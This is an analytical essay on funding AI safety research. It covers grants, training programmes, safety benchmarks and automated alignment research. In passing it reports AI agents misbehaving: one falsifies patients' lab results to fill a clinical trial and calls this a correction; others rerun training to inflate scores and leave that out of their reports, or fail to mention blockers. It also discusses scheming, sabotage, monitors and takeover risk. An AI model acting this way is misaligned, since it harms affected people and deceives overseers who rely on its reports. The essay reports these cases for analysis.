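Sometimes a grant depends less on the research than on what the organisation will become. In March 2017 Open Philanthropy, now Coefficient Giving, recommended $30 million for OpenAI over three years. It explained the decision publicly in *OpenAI General Support* (2017), largely because the grant was so large and unusual. Open Philanthropy's head, Karnofsky, would join OpenAI's board and oversee its safety and governance work with one other member, according to Good Ventures, the foundation of Cari Tuna and Dustin Moskovitz. Open Philanthropy expected most of the benefit to come from this partnership rather than from the research the grant would fund.

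Open Philanthropy gave MIRI much less in the same period. Its *Machine Intelligence Research Institute — General support (2017)* (2017) records a grant of $3.75 million over three years, an eighth of what OpenAI received. The year before, it had given $500,000 despite strong reservations about MIRI's research. A funder with doubts can start with a small grant like this and make a larger one if it becomes more confident.

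The OpenAI grant had critics from the start. Hoffman, in *OpenAI makes humanity less safe*, argued that OpenAI was probably not working on problems relevant to superintelligence. He wrote that by presenting its ordinary AI research as a path to safety, OpenAI would draw attention and money away from organisations concerned with long-term safety, such as MIRI. That prediction has mostly failed, since philanthropic funding for AI safety has grown enormously. The concern that the grant would help speed up AI has looked stronger since the release of ChatGPT.

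In 2026, one commenter on *AI safety is extremely bottlenecked on grantmakers* called Open Philanthropy's grant to OpenAI "fairly terrible with the benefit of hindsight" and asked for a public reflection on what went wrong. Defenders reply that the grant gave Open Philanthropy a voice in OpenAI's governance at an important early stage, and that OpenAI set some good precedents, though it also sped up AI.

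The grant's effect is unclear. OpenAI reportedly spent $7.9 million on cloud computing in 2017, about a quarter of its expenses, so $10 million a year would have covered nearly a third of its costs. But Microsoft invested $1 billion two years later, and OpenAI might have found other donors in the meantime. The board seat is also hard to value. Karnofsky left the board in 2021. When the board dismissed Sam Altman in November 2023, pressure from staff and investors brought him back within days, which suggests that board members had less power over the company than its formal rules implied.

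Coefficient Giving has spent more than a decade watching what its grants achieve, and it considers this experience one of its main advantages as a funder. But after nine years, people still disagree about whether its most famous AI grant did good or harm. Experience improves a funder's judgement only if someone can tell which decisions were right, and judging this grant depends on the same disputes about AI progress that people had in 2017.

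### Ways to fund research without agreement

A funder who can't pick the right direction still has to choose how to give money away, and each method needs a different kind of judgement.

A funder who spreads money across several directions doesn't need to know which will work, but does need to know which would fail for different reasons. *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective* (2025) offers some help by comparing how different techniques could fail. It finds that training on human feedback, training on feedback from another AI, and having a weaker model supervise a stronger one share almost all their weaknesses, so funding all three would do little to spread the risk.

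In an analysis of alignment techniques, Yoshua Bengio's Scientist AI and iterated distillation and amplification had the fewest weaknesses. In the second method, a person and AI assistants work together to produce better answers than either could alone, and a new AI learns to imitate the team. Both methods would probably make AI slower, more expensive or less capable, so companies that fear falling behind may not pay for them. This suggests that funders could support methods that might still work if the companies' favourites failed, without having to predict which methods will succeed. The analysis is theoretical, though, and all but one of the techniques could fail if good behaviour in training didn't carry over to new situations.

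A funder can give several people, often called regranters, their own budgets and let each choose projects independently. If each of five regranters has a 50% chance of approving a given good project and a 20% chance of approving a given bad one, the chance that at least one approves is 97% for the good project and 67% for the bad one. If a project needs three approvals instead, the chances fall to 50% and about 6%. Independent regranters therefore suit projects that can at worst waste money, but they are dangerous for work that could speed up AI development, because one optimistic regranter is enough to fund it.

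With this method, funders have to judge people instead of projects. One reader of the Coefficient Giving post proposed starting many people on very small grants, then giving larger budgets to those who chose well. That would work best for projects with quick, clear results. Another reader wanted Coefficient Giving to tell the Survival and Flourishing Fund why it had left particular groups short of money. The fund's temporary grantmakers would then avoid some mistakes, but they would also be less independent and could repeat Coefficient Giving's errors.

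A funder who offers a prize doesn't have to choose the researchers, but does have to ask a question whose answer would matter and be able to recognise a correct one. In 2022 the Alignment Research Center ran a contest on eliciting latent knowledge. It received 197 proposals and paid out $274,000. Nobody solved the problem, so most of the money went to ideas that raised new difficulties or got round known ones. The center could judge the entries because it had described the problem precisely and had a standard way of attacking proposed solutions. A contest for "the most important progress in alignment" would be far harder to run fairly. Prizes also favour people who can afford to work without pay until they win.

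Lotteries fit the evidence from the NIH well. In a funding lottery, reviewers reject the weak applications and grants are awarded at random among the rest. Fang and Casadevall have argued for this system, and New Zealand's Health Research Council has used one for some of its grants for more than a decade. The premise is that a funder can tell acceptable work from unacceptable work but can't rank the acceptable projects. Applicants would also have less reason to present every idea as the most promising in the field.

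A lottery would allow a fair comparison between funded and unfunded applicants, which alignment funding lacks. If 200 applicants pass the first review and 100 win at random, the two groups should start out similar, so later differences would show what the money achieved. But someone would still have to decide what to measure, and some losers would find money elsewhere, which would make the grants look less useful than they were. And if Wentworth is right that reviewers prefer the wrong problems, a lottery wouldn't fix that, because reviewers would still choose which projects enter it.

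The last method is to pay people to define problems before anyone tries to solve them. The Institute for Progress buys ideas and proposals from outsiders, while Atlas Computing, a nonprofit, is hiring full-time staff to find problems that nobody is responsible for and make them easier to take on. A precise question can expose a disagreement that vague terms hide. Sandbagging, for example, became testable by experiment only after someone had separated the fear of incompetent AI from the fear of a takeover.

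A funder who pays for definitions needs to know which questions are worth asking, but not which solution will work. Researchers who disagree about the answers can help identify those questions. If supporters and critics of debate both accept a test in advance, and each side says what result would change its mind, the funder has good reason to pay for the test.

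## What the field's growth since 2022 has bought

By Stephen McAleese's count, the number of technical AI safety staff doubled between 2022 and 2025, and funding has grown even faster. Some of the benefits should be visible by now, either in safer AI models or in research and researchers the field would otherwise lack.

### Eight hundred applications

Open calls for funding show how much work people will propose when money is available. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) received over 800 applications for the first round of the Alignment Project, a research fund that opened in July 2025. According to UK AISI's *Funding 60 projects to advance AI alignment research*, staff invited 101 full proposals and funded 60, so at most 7.5% of applications succeeded. By then, new backers including OpenAI had raised the fund's total to £27 million. That is enough for an average of £450,000 per project,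 though some of the money may be for later rounds.

Even if each of the 600 or so technical staff in McAleese's count had applied once, at least 200 applications would have come from other people. The applicants worked at 466 institutions in 42 countries, while his list had about 70 technical organisations. Plenty of people outside the field are therefore willing to work on alignment if paid. It is less clear how much of their work is worth paying for. A larger fund would have bought more good research if the 41 rejected full proposals were good and the money ran out, but worse research if they were weak.

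Some of the winners might have done similar work anyway. One grant supports LawZero's Scientist AI, which has far larger backers. Another went to Eva Silverstein and Surya Ganguli at Stanford, who want to make it easier to predict what a training run will produce. They will test a training method that Silverstein had already helped to develop, and check whether a change to the model's design speeds up training and improves performance. Success could advance capabilities as well as alignment, which is Richard Ngo's worry. Ganguli had won money for interpretability in an earlier Open Philanthropy call that gave out $15.7 million, so at least one outsider from that round was still interested in the subject years later. The new projects are too recent to judge by their results.

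In 2025 Coefficient Giving, then called Open Philanthropy, ran a larger call that it described as "partly an experiment" to measure demand. Its *Request for Proposals* (2025) offered about $40 million across 21 research areas and asked for only 300 words as a first step. Coefficient Giving later reported that the call had helped raise its spending on technical safety from $46 million in 2024 to $157 million in 2025, spread over more than 200 grants. The increase was nearly three times the planned $40 million, though some of it went to grants outside the call. Coefficient Giving didn't give the number of applicants alongside these figures, so we can't calculate an acceptance rate from them.

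The funder's preferences also shaped what it received. Open Philanthropy admitted that its list favoured areas its own evaluators knew. It warned that it would set a high bar for conceptual work on the risks of powerful AI and for entirely new plans to align systems far beyond human ability. Yudkowsky and Wentworth think the field badly needs work of this kind. If the 200 grants include little of it, the warning may have discouraged applicants.

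Coefficient Giving explained the increase by saying that more capable models had made safety experiments easier by early 2025, so the field no longer lacked useful research approaches but was short of funding and talent. Researchers with the same budget would therefore have achieved more in 2025 than in 2022 because they had better models to study, which makes it harder to credit the money with the results.

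OpenAI had tried an open call earlier, in December 2023, when it joined Eric Schmidt, a former chief executive of Google, in offering $10 million for research on aligning superhuman AI. OpenAI's *Superalignment Fast Grants* offered $100,000 to $2 million to academic labs, nonprofits and individuals, and $150,000 fellowships to graduate students. Applicants needed no experience in alignment. OpenAI asked the winners for a short email every quarter and expected them to publish. But it dissolved its Superalignment team in May 2024. The terms of the call don't show how many people applied or won, and the winners were free to publish separately, so outsiders can't easily tell what the $10 million bought.

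OpenAI now has a fellowship for outside researchers, which runs from September 2026 to February 2027. According to The Next Web's *OpenAI launched a safety fellowship*, each fellow should produce something substantial, such as a paper or a dataset. That will make the output easier to count, but it won't make its value easier to judge. The count also depends on which work people classify as alignment. For example, Frontier Model Forum's *Announcement of New AI Safety Fund Grantees* lists 11 recipients of over $5 million in total. One is building monitors to catch scheming AI agents, while another is working on detecting biological threats.

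### What became of MATS alumni

Training programmes publish more about their results than most funders do. MATS says that 80% of the alumni who finished before 2025 work on AI safety or security, and that 10% co-founded active organisations in the field. Those organisations include Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, and Timaeus, some of whose staff later helped start Resolution. When it advertised its summer 2026 programme, MATS reported 446 fellows and more than 150 papers, about one paper for every three fellows.

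These employment figures depend partly on who answers the surveys. *MATS Alumni Impact Analysis* (utilistrutil, 2024) reported that 78% of respondents were working on alignment or the control of AI systems, but only 72 people had replied, or 46% of the alumni from the first four programmes. The share among all these alumni would be about 36% if none of the others worked in these areas, and about 90% if all of them did. A 2025 survey had 123 respondents, and MATS warned that successful alumni were more likely to take part.

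Some alumni also went to work on capabilities. MATS listed three, two of whom did at least some work at Anthropic on pretraining, the stage in which a model acquires most of its general abilities. A few such jobs don't cancel the benefit of the others, but a count of people who entered the industry wouldn't distinguish between them.

Even a complete survey couldn't show how much MATS changed its fellows' careers. That would require knowing what the same people would have done without it:

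effect of the programme = share of fellows now in the field − share of the same fellows who would be in the field anyway

Nobody can observe what share of fellows would have worked in the field without MATS. If it is 65%, MATS raised the share by 15 percentage points, to 80%. Comparing fellows with rejected applicants wouldn't isolate this effect, because MATS chose the fellows for their promise. If 40% of the rejected applicants now work in the field, the gap between the groups is 40 points, of which 15 come from the programme and 25 from how MATS chose its fellows. *Chapter 6 Matching*, a chapter on statistical methods, calls those 25 points selection bias. This bias could be large for a programme as selective as MATS.

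The field may also gain less than the fellows do. In the 2025 survey, 32 alumni said MATS had improved their research or technical skills, 30 said it had strengthened their CVs, 24 mentioned professional contacts and 21 mentioned a mentor's reference. Better skills add to what the field can do, but a better CV may only help one person get a job that someone almost as good would otherwise have taken. Founders create jobs, so the 10% who started organisations may matter more than the 80% who work in the field, if they wouldn't have started them without MATS.

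Recent growth has had little time to produce anything. All ten respondents from the fifth round of MATS had published since the programme, but only six of the 18 in the newest group surveyed had. Many fellows will finish in 2026, and most of them will publish later. Those who attended other programmes may also do less well than MATS alumni. In *Talent Constraints in AI Safety*, Zurek doubted that much more than 80% of fellows stayed in the field across all advanced fellowships, and thought the share could be lower for short or remote ones.

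### Safety scores that rise with ability

More papers and researchers would matter little if AI models were no safer. Developers often measure safety with benchmarks, which are standard sets of questions or tasks. But a model may score higher on a benchmark because it is generally more capable, not because anyone made progress on safety.

In *Safetywashing*, Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024) checked how often this happens. They collected the scores of 26 chat models on 12 ordinary tests of knowledge and reasoning, then used principal component analysis to find the weighted mix of scores on which the models differed most. This mix accounted for about 71% of the variation in the scores, and they used each model's score on it as a measure of its general capability. Finally, they correlated the models' capability ranking with their ranking on each safety benchmark, where a higher score always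 means a safer result. A correlation of 1 means the two rankings are identical, and −1 means one is the reverse of the other.

| Benchmark | What it tests | Correlation with capability |
|---|---|---|
| QuALITY | Understanding long passages | 0.89 |
| ETHICS | Recognising everyday moral considerations | 0.82 |
| TruthfulQA | Avoiding common misconceptions | 0.81 |
| MT-Bench | Giving answers that people prefer | 0.79 |
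| GPQA | Answering graduate-level science questions | 0.78 |
| Discrim-Eval | Treating groups of people equally | 0.33 |
| MACHIAVELLI | Avoiding unethical behaviour in text games | −0.50 |
| Sycophancy | Not repeating the user's preferred answer | −0.67 |

Ordinary capability tests correlated with one another at about 0.68 on average, so the first five benchmarks correlated with general capability at least as strongly as those tests did with each other. A company could train a larger model, report a better score on TruthfulQA and present it as progress on safety, which Ren and colleagues call safetywashing. The results for ETHICS and MACHIAVELLI also show that a model can get better at recognising what is right without becoming more likely to do it.

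The way a score is calculated can create the same problem. Suppose one model is 50% sure of each answer and is right half the time, while another is 90% sure and right 90% of the time. Both models' confidence matches their accuracy exactly. The Brier score, a common measure that averages the squared gap between confidence and outcome, gives the first model 0.25 and the second 0.09, where lower is better. The second model scores better only because it is right more often. Ren and colleagues found a correlation of about 0.96 between language models' accuracy and their results on the Brier score, but only 0.20 for a measure that isolates the error in their confidence.

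Ren and colleagues' results don't show that safety research has achieved nothing. The companies with the most capable models may also do the most safety work, which would produce a high correlation even if that work was effective. QuALITY and GPQA are also poor stand-ins for scalable oversight. Researchers use questions from these benchmarks to test how much help improves a judge's accuracy, which a model's own score doesn't measure.

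Later studies have found no single relationship between capability and safety. *PropensityBench* (2025), which measured how readily models take harmful actions, found a correlation of only about 0.10 between general capability and safety. In *LPS-Bench* (2026), more capable models generally behaved more safely when operating a computer, even though the score excluded runs in which the model failed to carry out the task. In *HEARSAYBENCH* (2026), which tests how models apply human rights to people's lives, Claude Opus 4.8 scored much higher than Claude Sonnet 4.6 on capability and slightly worse on avoiding harm.

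Incompetence can look like danger or like safety, depending on the test. *Using large language models for embodied planning introduces systematic safety risks* (2026) had models plan tasks for robots and found that the share of safe plans was roughly:

share of plans that can be carried out × share of those plans that are safe

Among 18 open models, the second share stayed between 38% and 57% regardless of model size. If the second share is 50%, and a larger model raises the first share from 40% to 80%, the safety rate doubles from 20% to 40% although the model is no more careful. On AgentHarm, a test of whether agents will carry out harmful tasks, lower capability can instead raise the safety score, because a model that tries to do harm and fails counts as safe. *Safety, or Just Capability?* (Wang, Han and colleagues, 2026) compared 18 models on AgentHarm and two other tests. The small Llama-3.1-8B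 was the safest on AgentHarm, but on another test it recognised only 4% of harmless records as harmless.

A developer who reported a single safety score could therefore give a very misleading picture. Wang and colleagues also found that a program that called every record unsafe would have beaten five of 21 real models on one benchmark's main score. A sample of seven models seemed to show a clear trade-off between two kinds of safety, but the trade-off disappeared when the team tested 18.

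Comparing old and new models on the same tasks gives a better idea of progress. *A Benchmark for Evaluating Outcome-Driven Constraint Violations in Autonomous AI Agents* (Li, Fung and colleagues, 2025) tested agents in 40 situations where breaking a rule would help them reach a target. In one, an agent had to invite 50 eligible patients to a clinical trial but found only 30. It changed the laboratory results of 25 others so they would qualify, and called this a data correction. The rate of such violations rose from older to current models in four model families and fell in five.

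Sycophancy is a more hopeful example. *The Granularity Gap* (2026) found that Google's larger Gemini 2.5 model was more sycophantic than the smaller one, in line with the 2024 pattern. In the next generation, both sizes were less sycophantic, and the larger models were slightly less so than the smaller one. This suggests that more capable models don't have to be more sycophantic, but Google had a commercial reason to fix a fault that users notice.

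Developers' choices seem to affect how safe their models are. Wang and colleagues compared models with similar capability scores from seven organisations and found substantial differences in safety. In Li and colleagues' tests, Claude Opus 4.7 committed no violations in 80 runs, while xAI's Grok 4.20 committed violations in 63% of its runs. By Olson's count, xAI had only two or three safety staff. But OpenAI had more safety staff than Anthropic, and its GPT-5.5 committed violations in 21% of runs, so headcount alone doesn't explain the results. The results also can't show how much a company's methods drew on research that donors had paid for elsewhere.

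### Level scores and nineteen incidents

OpenAI's latest results are mixed as well. According to its *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (2026), the new models scored about the same as the earlier GPT-6 Astra on most alignment tests. They took fewer improper actions in simulated workplace tasks, but in two tests they more often failed to mention what had blocked their work, such as a missing file. According to Fortune's *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents* (2026), OpenAI had by then published 19 cases of misbehaving agents, most of them from May or June.

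This could mean that years of growing investment have failed, or that safety has kept up with much more capable systems. Both are possible because alignment gets harder as models take on longer tasks with less supervision. Suppose an agent has a 0.1% chance of doing something improper at each step. In a ten-step task, it has about a 1% chance of misbehaving at least once. If safety researchers cut the risk per step to 0.01%, but a more capable agent takes on 1,000-step tasks, the chance of misbehaviour during a task rises to about 9.5%. Users would see far more misbehaviour, although without the research the chance would have been about 63%.

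The number of published incidents also depends on how many agents are running and how closely the company monitors them. If the company halves the rate of misbehaviour while its customers run ten times as many tasks, there will be five times as many incidents. Better monitoring could raise the published total further.

Good results are just as hard to credit to safety funding, since companies fix some faults for commercial reasons and a model may behave well only because it detects that it is being tested. Repeating an old test keeps the tasks the same, but they may be easy for newer models or covered in their training data. Scores on new, harder tests can't be compared directly with the old ones.

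### Applicants on either side of the line

Funders could learn more by tracking applicants who narrowly won or narrowly missed a grant. If the cutoff is 70, luck probably explains much of the difference between an applicant who scores 71 and one who scores 69. If funders follow many such pairs for several years, later differences between winners and losers should mostly come from the grant. The comparison also comes close to measuring the marginal return, because extra money would go to applicants near the cutoff.

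Education researchers have used this method on a large scale. *Marginal Returns to Public Universities* (2025) compared people who narrowly won or missed admission to the 35 public universities in Texas. The typical student who narrowly got in was 12 percentage points more likely to earn a bachelor's degree and eventually earned 8% more. In New York, Abdulkadiroglu and colleagues found no measurable gain from attending a sought-after, top-graded school that selected its pupils, while top-graded schools that admitted pupils by lottery did raise achievement. A selective fellowship could likewise have very successful alumni without having helped them much.

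MATS already has much of the information needed to compare applicants who narrowly received offers with those who narrowly missed them. In its analysis of the summer 2026 programme, MATS (2026) reported about 2,200 applicants, 120 offers and 63 people on the waiting list. Mentors ranked their own applicants, so each mentor would have a separate cutoff between the lowest-ranked people who received offers and the highest-ranked people who didn't. The earlier cutoff, where automated scoring reduced the field to about 600, would be useless for this comparison because people just above it had almost no chance of an offer.

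This comparison is more credible because selection was unreliable. In three earlier rounds, application information explained 8% to 34% of the differences in how mentors later rated fellows. A coding test helped predict who got in, but not how well they did. Many people on the waiting list were therefore probably as promising as some of those who got offers. Some of them will have taken places that others declined, so a fair comparison would group people by whether they were initially offered a place or put on the waiting list.

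The main difficulty is the small sample. With 60 people on each side of the funding line, researchers could reliably detect a difference of at least about 26 percentage points in the share still working on alignment. With 300 on each side, which would take about five rounds, they could detect a difference of about 11 points. The Alignment Project rejected only 41 full proposals. If UK AISI compared the best 20 of these with the weakest 20 winners, it could reliably detect only a difference of at least about 44 points. It would therefore need to add later rounds or combine its data with another funder's.

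Funders can easily lose this kind of evidence. For example, when Open Philanthropy took part in an early call for AI safety research, its adviser Dario Amodei argued for 11 proposals to reach the second round, and ten did. Open Philanthropy believed those ten would have failed without his support. Of those ten, four won grants, four did not, and Open Philanthropy's notes didn't show how the other two had dropped out. Eight proposals are too few for a statistical comparison, but later follow-up could still have shown what the four unsuccessful teams did without the money. Open Philanthropy was unsure how much difference Amodei's presence had made.

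Public records can't replace a funder's own files because they leave out the applicants who were turned down. Manifund's *Trace*, for example, collects AI safety grants from public sources, so it doesn't cover rejected applications. Funders would have to keep every applicant's score and ask applicants for permission to contact them later. Some funders may have no scores to keep. The former lobbying group head who wanted more advocates also complained that the main AI safety funders judged most governance applications informally, without written criteria.

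After three years, researchers could check whether each person was still working on alignment, had money from another source, or had finished the proposed project. They could also ask experts who disagree about which directions matter to judge the quality of the work without knowing who had won a grant. Even a good result would apply only to applicants near the funding cutoff that year. It wouldn't show what would happen if funders tripled the number of grants, because the extra applicants might be weaker and would compete for the same mentors.

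## Whether money can buy AI research labour instead

Every plan for growing the field so far has had to allow for the time it takes to train people, but AI agents could remove that delay. If an agent can do an alignment researcher's job, a funder can buy computing power and get the equivalent of a thousand new researchers within weeks, without recruiting or mentoring anyone. The shortage of experienced people would then matter much less, and the case for very large budgets would be much stronger. Whether this works depends on which parts of the job agents can do, and on whether anyone can tell if the work is good.

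### Why Resolution starts with theory

Resolution, the nonprofit that received the $160 million grant, plans to rely heavily on AI agents, and its founders expect most of their impact to come from automation. When it launched in June 2026, Resolution said it was trying this now because coding agents had improved so quickly since late 2025 that they could run experiments, and because AI models had begun to produce new mathematics, such as a disproof of Erdős's unit distance conjecture, a famous problem in geometry. The founders first hoped to raise $100 million to $150 million, and prepared to seek at least ten times as much if the early work went well.

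They think agents are better suited to theory than to experiments, because a program can check a proof. Geoffrey Irving, Resolution's chief scientist, told 80,000 Hours that a proof is a "purely verifiable reward". An agent can try thousands of arguments and keep only those that pass the check, and developers can train the next model on the successes.

Experiments are easier to game than theory. Suppose an AI agent has to reduce the number of deceptive answers a model gives on a test of 500 questions. It could make the model more honest, find a change that affects only those 500 questions, or repeat the same training fifty times and report the luckiest result. All three would improve the score. This is why Resolution argues that theory has "more sources of ground truth than empirical metric climbing".

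Resolution will still run experiments, so that a false result has to get past both theory and experiment. If a proof about a simplified network is correct but predicts the wrong behaviour in a real one, an experiment can reveal the error. If an agent has gamed a metric, there may be no theory that explains its success. People will choose the definitions and decide what is worth proving, while agents test conjectures, look for counterexamples and run calculations. The founders admit that current models lack the judgement of the best human researchers, and they aren't confident that automation will work in time.

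Buying AI labour has diminishing returns too. AI companies charge by the token, a short piece of text, and Irving expects each extra token spent on one research area to add less than the last. He gives this as a reason to keep funding several areas even if one is doing better than the others. Funders may also be unable to buy access to the best agents. AI companies keep some of their strongest models to themselves for long periods, and Resolution's founders expect that a nonprofit may need expensive security before a company will share one.

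### What a proof checker can't check

The evidence that AI can do the mathematics is now very strong. In October 2026 OpenAI released solutions to 90 of the top 500 open problems in mathematics, using an average of three hours of high-end computing per problem, according to Zvi Mowshowitz's *AI #189*.

The unit distance conjecture, which encouraged Resolution's founders, is an example of such a problem because it is hard but exactly defined. It concerns how many pairs of points can be exactly one unit apart among a given number of points on a flat surface. Paul Erdős guessed that the number of pairs could grow only slightly faster than the number of points, but this has been disproved.

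This is encouraging for alignment theory, much of which is mathematics. For example, researchers use complexity theory, the study of how much computation a problem requires, to analyse debate and other kinds of scalable oversight. If they can state a question about debate as precisely as Erdős stated his problems, an agent may now be able to answer it.

But mathematicians had already stated that question precisely, and alignment has few questions like it. A proof checker can confirm that a conclusion follows from its assumptions, but not that the assumptions describe a real AI system. For example, an agent might prove that the honest side always wins a debate if it can point to the flaw in its opponent's argument. Lean would accept a valid proof of this even though the honest side can't always do that. At OpenAI, Beth Barnes ran experiments in which people debated physics problems in front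 of a judge who didn't know the answers. Dishonest debaters could win by making an argument so complicated that neither side could find the mistake in it, then asking why their opponent couldn't show the flaw if there really was one. Researchers discovered this problem by watching people debate, not by proving theorems, and Irving says nobody has a good solution to it.

As proofs become easier to produce, it therefore becomes more valuable to know what to prove. Irving is hopeful because so few people have looked for the right definitions, and he thinks fairly simple mathematics may be enough. If he is right, a few good theorists with large computing budgets could make progress within a year, but if the definitions take decades to find, faster proofs will save little time.

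### Agents at the AI companies

Agents have already had some success with alignment experiments, particularly in weak-to-strong training. This imitates the problem of people supervising a system smarter than they are. A weak model labels a set of examples, making some mistakes, and a stronger model learns from the labels. Researchers then calculate:

performance gap recovered = (strong model's score − weak model's score) ÷ (strong model's score with correct labels − weak model's score)

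If the weak model scores 60%, the strong model would score 90% with correct labels, and it scores 75% with the weak model's labels, it has recovered half the gap. In 2026 Wen and colleagues had several agents work in parallel on improving this kind of training. The agents did better than people in a limited comparison, according to Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*

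That is real alignment research, done faster with computing power. But people chose the measure and had the correct answers needed to calculate it. Nobody will have those answers for a system that knows more than any person, and human supervisors may make different mistakes than a weak model does. In *Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think*, Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026) warn that agents will eventually design such measures themselves. A flaw in one would then affect all the research that relied on it.

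Most of the companies' own reports are about AI development in general, and OpenAI and Anthropic both sell the models they are praising. OpenAI announced that GPT-5.6 Sol had helped with the later stages of training a smaller model, Luna, and had saved its researchers several weeks. Kirgis and colleagues noticed that OpenAI didn't mention this in the model's 81-page safety and capability report. Anthropic said in June that people made only a single-digit percentage of the decisions about research direction (reported in The Decoder's *OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol autonomously post-trained the smaller Luna model*). OpenAI reported that the share of its research computing used to run coding models had grown 100-fold in six months, but acknowledged that this doesn't in itself measure progress (quoted in Mowshowitz's *Better Call Sol The Workhorse*).

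METR, a testing organisation, made a more independent estimate after examining Anthropic's internal data for 11 weeks. It concluded that by October 2026 Anthropic was improving its AI about twice as fast as a year earlier, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times (Rodriguez, *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?*). METR attributed about 80% of the speed-up to Anthropic's use of its own AI, but Anthropic redacted most of the reasoning behind that figure, so outsiders have to trust METR's judgement. The estimate also covers only abilities that are easy to measure. It is good evidence that computing power can replace some research labour, but it concerns research that makes AI more capable, which isn't the same as making it safer.

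### Six days to write a paper

Agents have done much worse when they had to come up with the ideas. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes a test in which Epoch AI, a research group that tracks trends in AI, asked GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5 to invent a better way to train a language model. Each had 3,000 hours of computing on specialised chips. Epoch AI compared their work with a recent method by human researchers that neither model had seen, in which a model learns from its own earlier mistakes.

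Sol's method achieved 15% of the human method's gain, or 35% ignoring how much it slowed training. Even that gain seems to have come from copying older techniques. Fable 5's method brought no improvement. Both models repeated nearly identical training runs to get a better score by chance, and their transcripts show that they recognised this would inflate the results. Fable 5 wrote that some reruns were "purely to fish for better checkpoints", but its final report mentioned them only in passing. Sol's report left out its own reruns. A funder who bought many such reports would still need people to find out which were true.

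Newer models still didn't fully match the human method, even though their training data probably included it. Owen and Bye concluded that agents struggle both to think of ideas and to carry them out.

Kirgis and colleagues tested AI agents on research with no single score to improve. They gave agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 the central questions of two papers submitted to NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, but not yet public. The agents had six days, $3,000 to spend on AI models and extra money for experiments. The papers' original authors reviewed the agents' work as conference submissions, scoring one 2 out of 6 and the other 1 out of 6, both clear rejections.

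The agents did all the engineering without help and proposed directions that closely resembled the human researchers' own, but ruled them out after testing them on small or artificial datasets. AI reviewers pointed out many of the faults that the human reviewers later found, but the agents mostly responded by adding caveats instead of redesigning the research. Within ten hours, both agents had abandoned their most ambitious aims. A larger budget would have made no difference, because both finished with over half of their $3,000 unspent, although their instructions encouraged them to use it.

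Two papers are a very small sample, and the reviewers knew that AI had written the submissions and may have preferred their own approach. Repeating one project with GPT-5.6 Sol and different software produced nearly all the same failures, so the choice of model doesn't explain the result. In *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research*, Kapoor and Narayanan (2026) acknowledged that they are known for doubting forecasts of explosive AI progress, and said they had recruited collaborators who disagreed with them. Developers have since released better models, but when Hong (2026) tried six models on real tasks from Epoch AI's work in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, none met Epoch's standard for employees.

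These failures don't contradict METR's estimate, because much of AI development consists of improving a known score, which agents do well. *Automated AI R&D and AI Alignment* reasonably points out that many alignment tasks are also ordinary software engineering. Agents could probably speed up many of Karnofsky's 39 projects, which have clear end points. The tests give much less reason to expect agents to find the new approaches that Wentworth and Yudkowsky think the field needs.

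### Research that looks right

In an April 2025 talk at Anthropic, published as *Video and transcript of talk on automating alignment*, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith called automating alignment research "basically the key question for solving alignment". His goal is an AI system that can do alignment research as well as the best people. In *Can we safely automate alignment research?*, from the same month, he argued that there is a real chance of building one safely, but many ways to fail. The AI might sabotage the work, people might be unable to judge its quality, or there might be too little time or computing power.

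Carlsmith would begin with experimental work, whose results people can test, and use what they learn to help automate conceptual work, which they often can't test. Resolution would make more use of mathematics from the start. Both plans start with work that people can check but eventually have to move beyond it, because no experiment or proof can settle what the evidence implies about a system nobody has built yet.

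A commenter on the LessWrong copy of *Can we safely automate alignment research?* replied that capabilities research may be easier to automate than alignment research, because companies can ultimately judge their progress by revenue and try again after a failure. Judgements about alignment depend on people who may be wrong, and some failures could be permanent. The commenter thought that if this disadvantage exists, no amount of effort on automating alignment could remove it.

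Irving makes a similar argument. Suppose that once AI surpasses people, each new model has a 20% chance of being less capable than its developers hoped, and a 20% chance of being dangerously misaligned. The developers will notice and fix a weak model, but a misaligned one might take control before they can fix it. Over five generations, the chance that no model is dangerously misaligned would be about 33%. Jan Leike and others who expect developers to learn from repeated failures would disagree, because they think the failures will be small enough to survive.

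Irving, Resolution's chief scientist, helped Bowkis and colleagues write the most detailed criticism of automated alignment, which sets out the main objections to his own plan. They argue that automated alignment could fail even if no agent tries to sabotage it. Developers train agents to produce work that people approve of, which removes the errors people notice and leaves those they miss. Agents also make mistakes that reviewers may not think to look for. For example, an agent might put a test for scheming in a file whose name reveals the test's purpose to the model being tested.

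People can draw the wrong conclusion from a set of papers even if each paper is correct. Suppose there is a 50% chance that a new model is scheming, and AI agents write ten papers, each reporting a result that is twice as likely if the model isn't scheming. If the papers are independent, the chance of scheming falls to about 0.1%. If all ten depend on the same assumption about how models behave, they may provide no more evidence than one paper, which would leave the chance at 33%. Papers by copies of one model are especially likely to share assumptions. Human researchers share assumptions too, but a funder can at least hire people who disagree with one another.

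Bowkis and colleagues suggest some ways to measure the problem, such as having one AI hide errors in a collection of papers while people and other agents try to find them. This would show which kinds of error reviewers miss, but not whether they would also miss the errors of a much more capable system.

### A twenty-week study with agents

The value of AI labour depends on how much of a project it can speed up. Epoch AI's "Toward an O*NET for AI R&D" divides AI research into more than sixty tasks and rates how far current systems automate each one. The table gives a similar breakdown, with illustrative times, for an invented study of whether a monitoring program can catch a deceptive model.

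| Step | People alone | People with agents |
|---|---|---|
| Choose the question and define deception | 3 weeks | 3 weeks |
| Write the software | 6 weeks | 0.3 weeks |
| Train and test the models | 4 weeks | 2 weeks |
| Analyse the results and draft the paper | 3 weeks | 0.3 weeks |
| Check the work and judge what it means for stronger systems | 4 weeks | 6 weeks |
| Total | 20 weeks | 11.6 weeks |

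The agents write the software twenty times faster, and extra computing power halves the training time, but the whole study gets only 1.7 times faster. Checking takes longer because the researchers have to look for inflated results and unfamiliar mistakes. Even if the agents finished their three steps instantly, the study would still take nine weeks. Computer scientists call this limit Amdahl's law, and serial time limits the gains from hiring in a similar way.

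Agents could also run many studies at once, but an experienced researcher would still have to choose the question and check the work for each one. In this example, those two steps take seven weeks without agents and nine with them. If senior researchers' time limits the field, and there are enough juniors to do the rest, agents could reduce the number of studies the field completes. Agents would increase that number if seniors saved more than two weeks per study by not supervising juniors, or if checking became easier.

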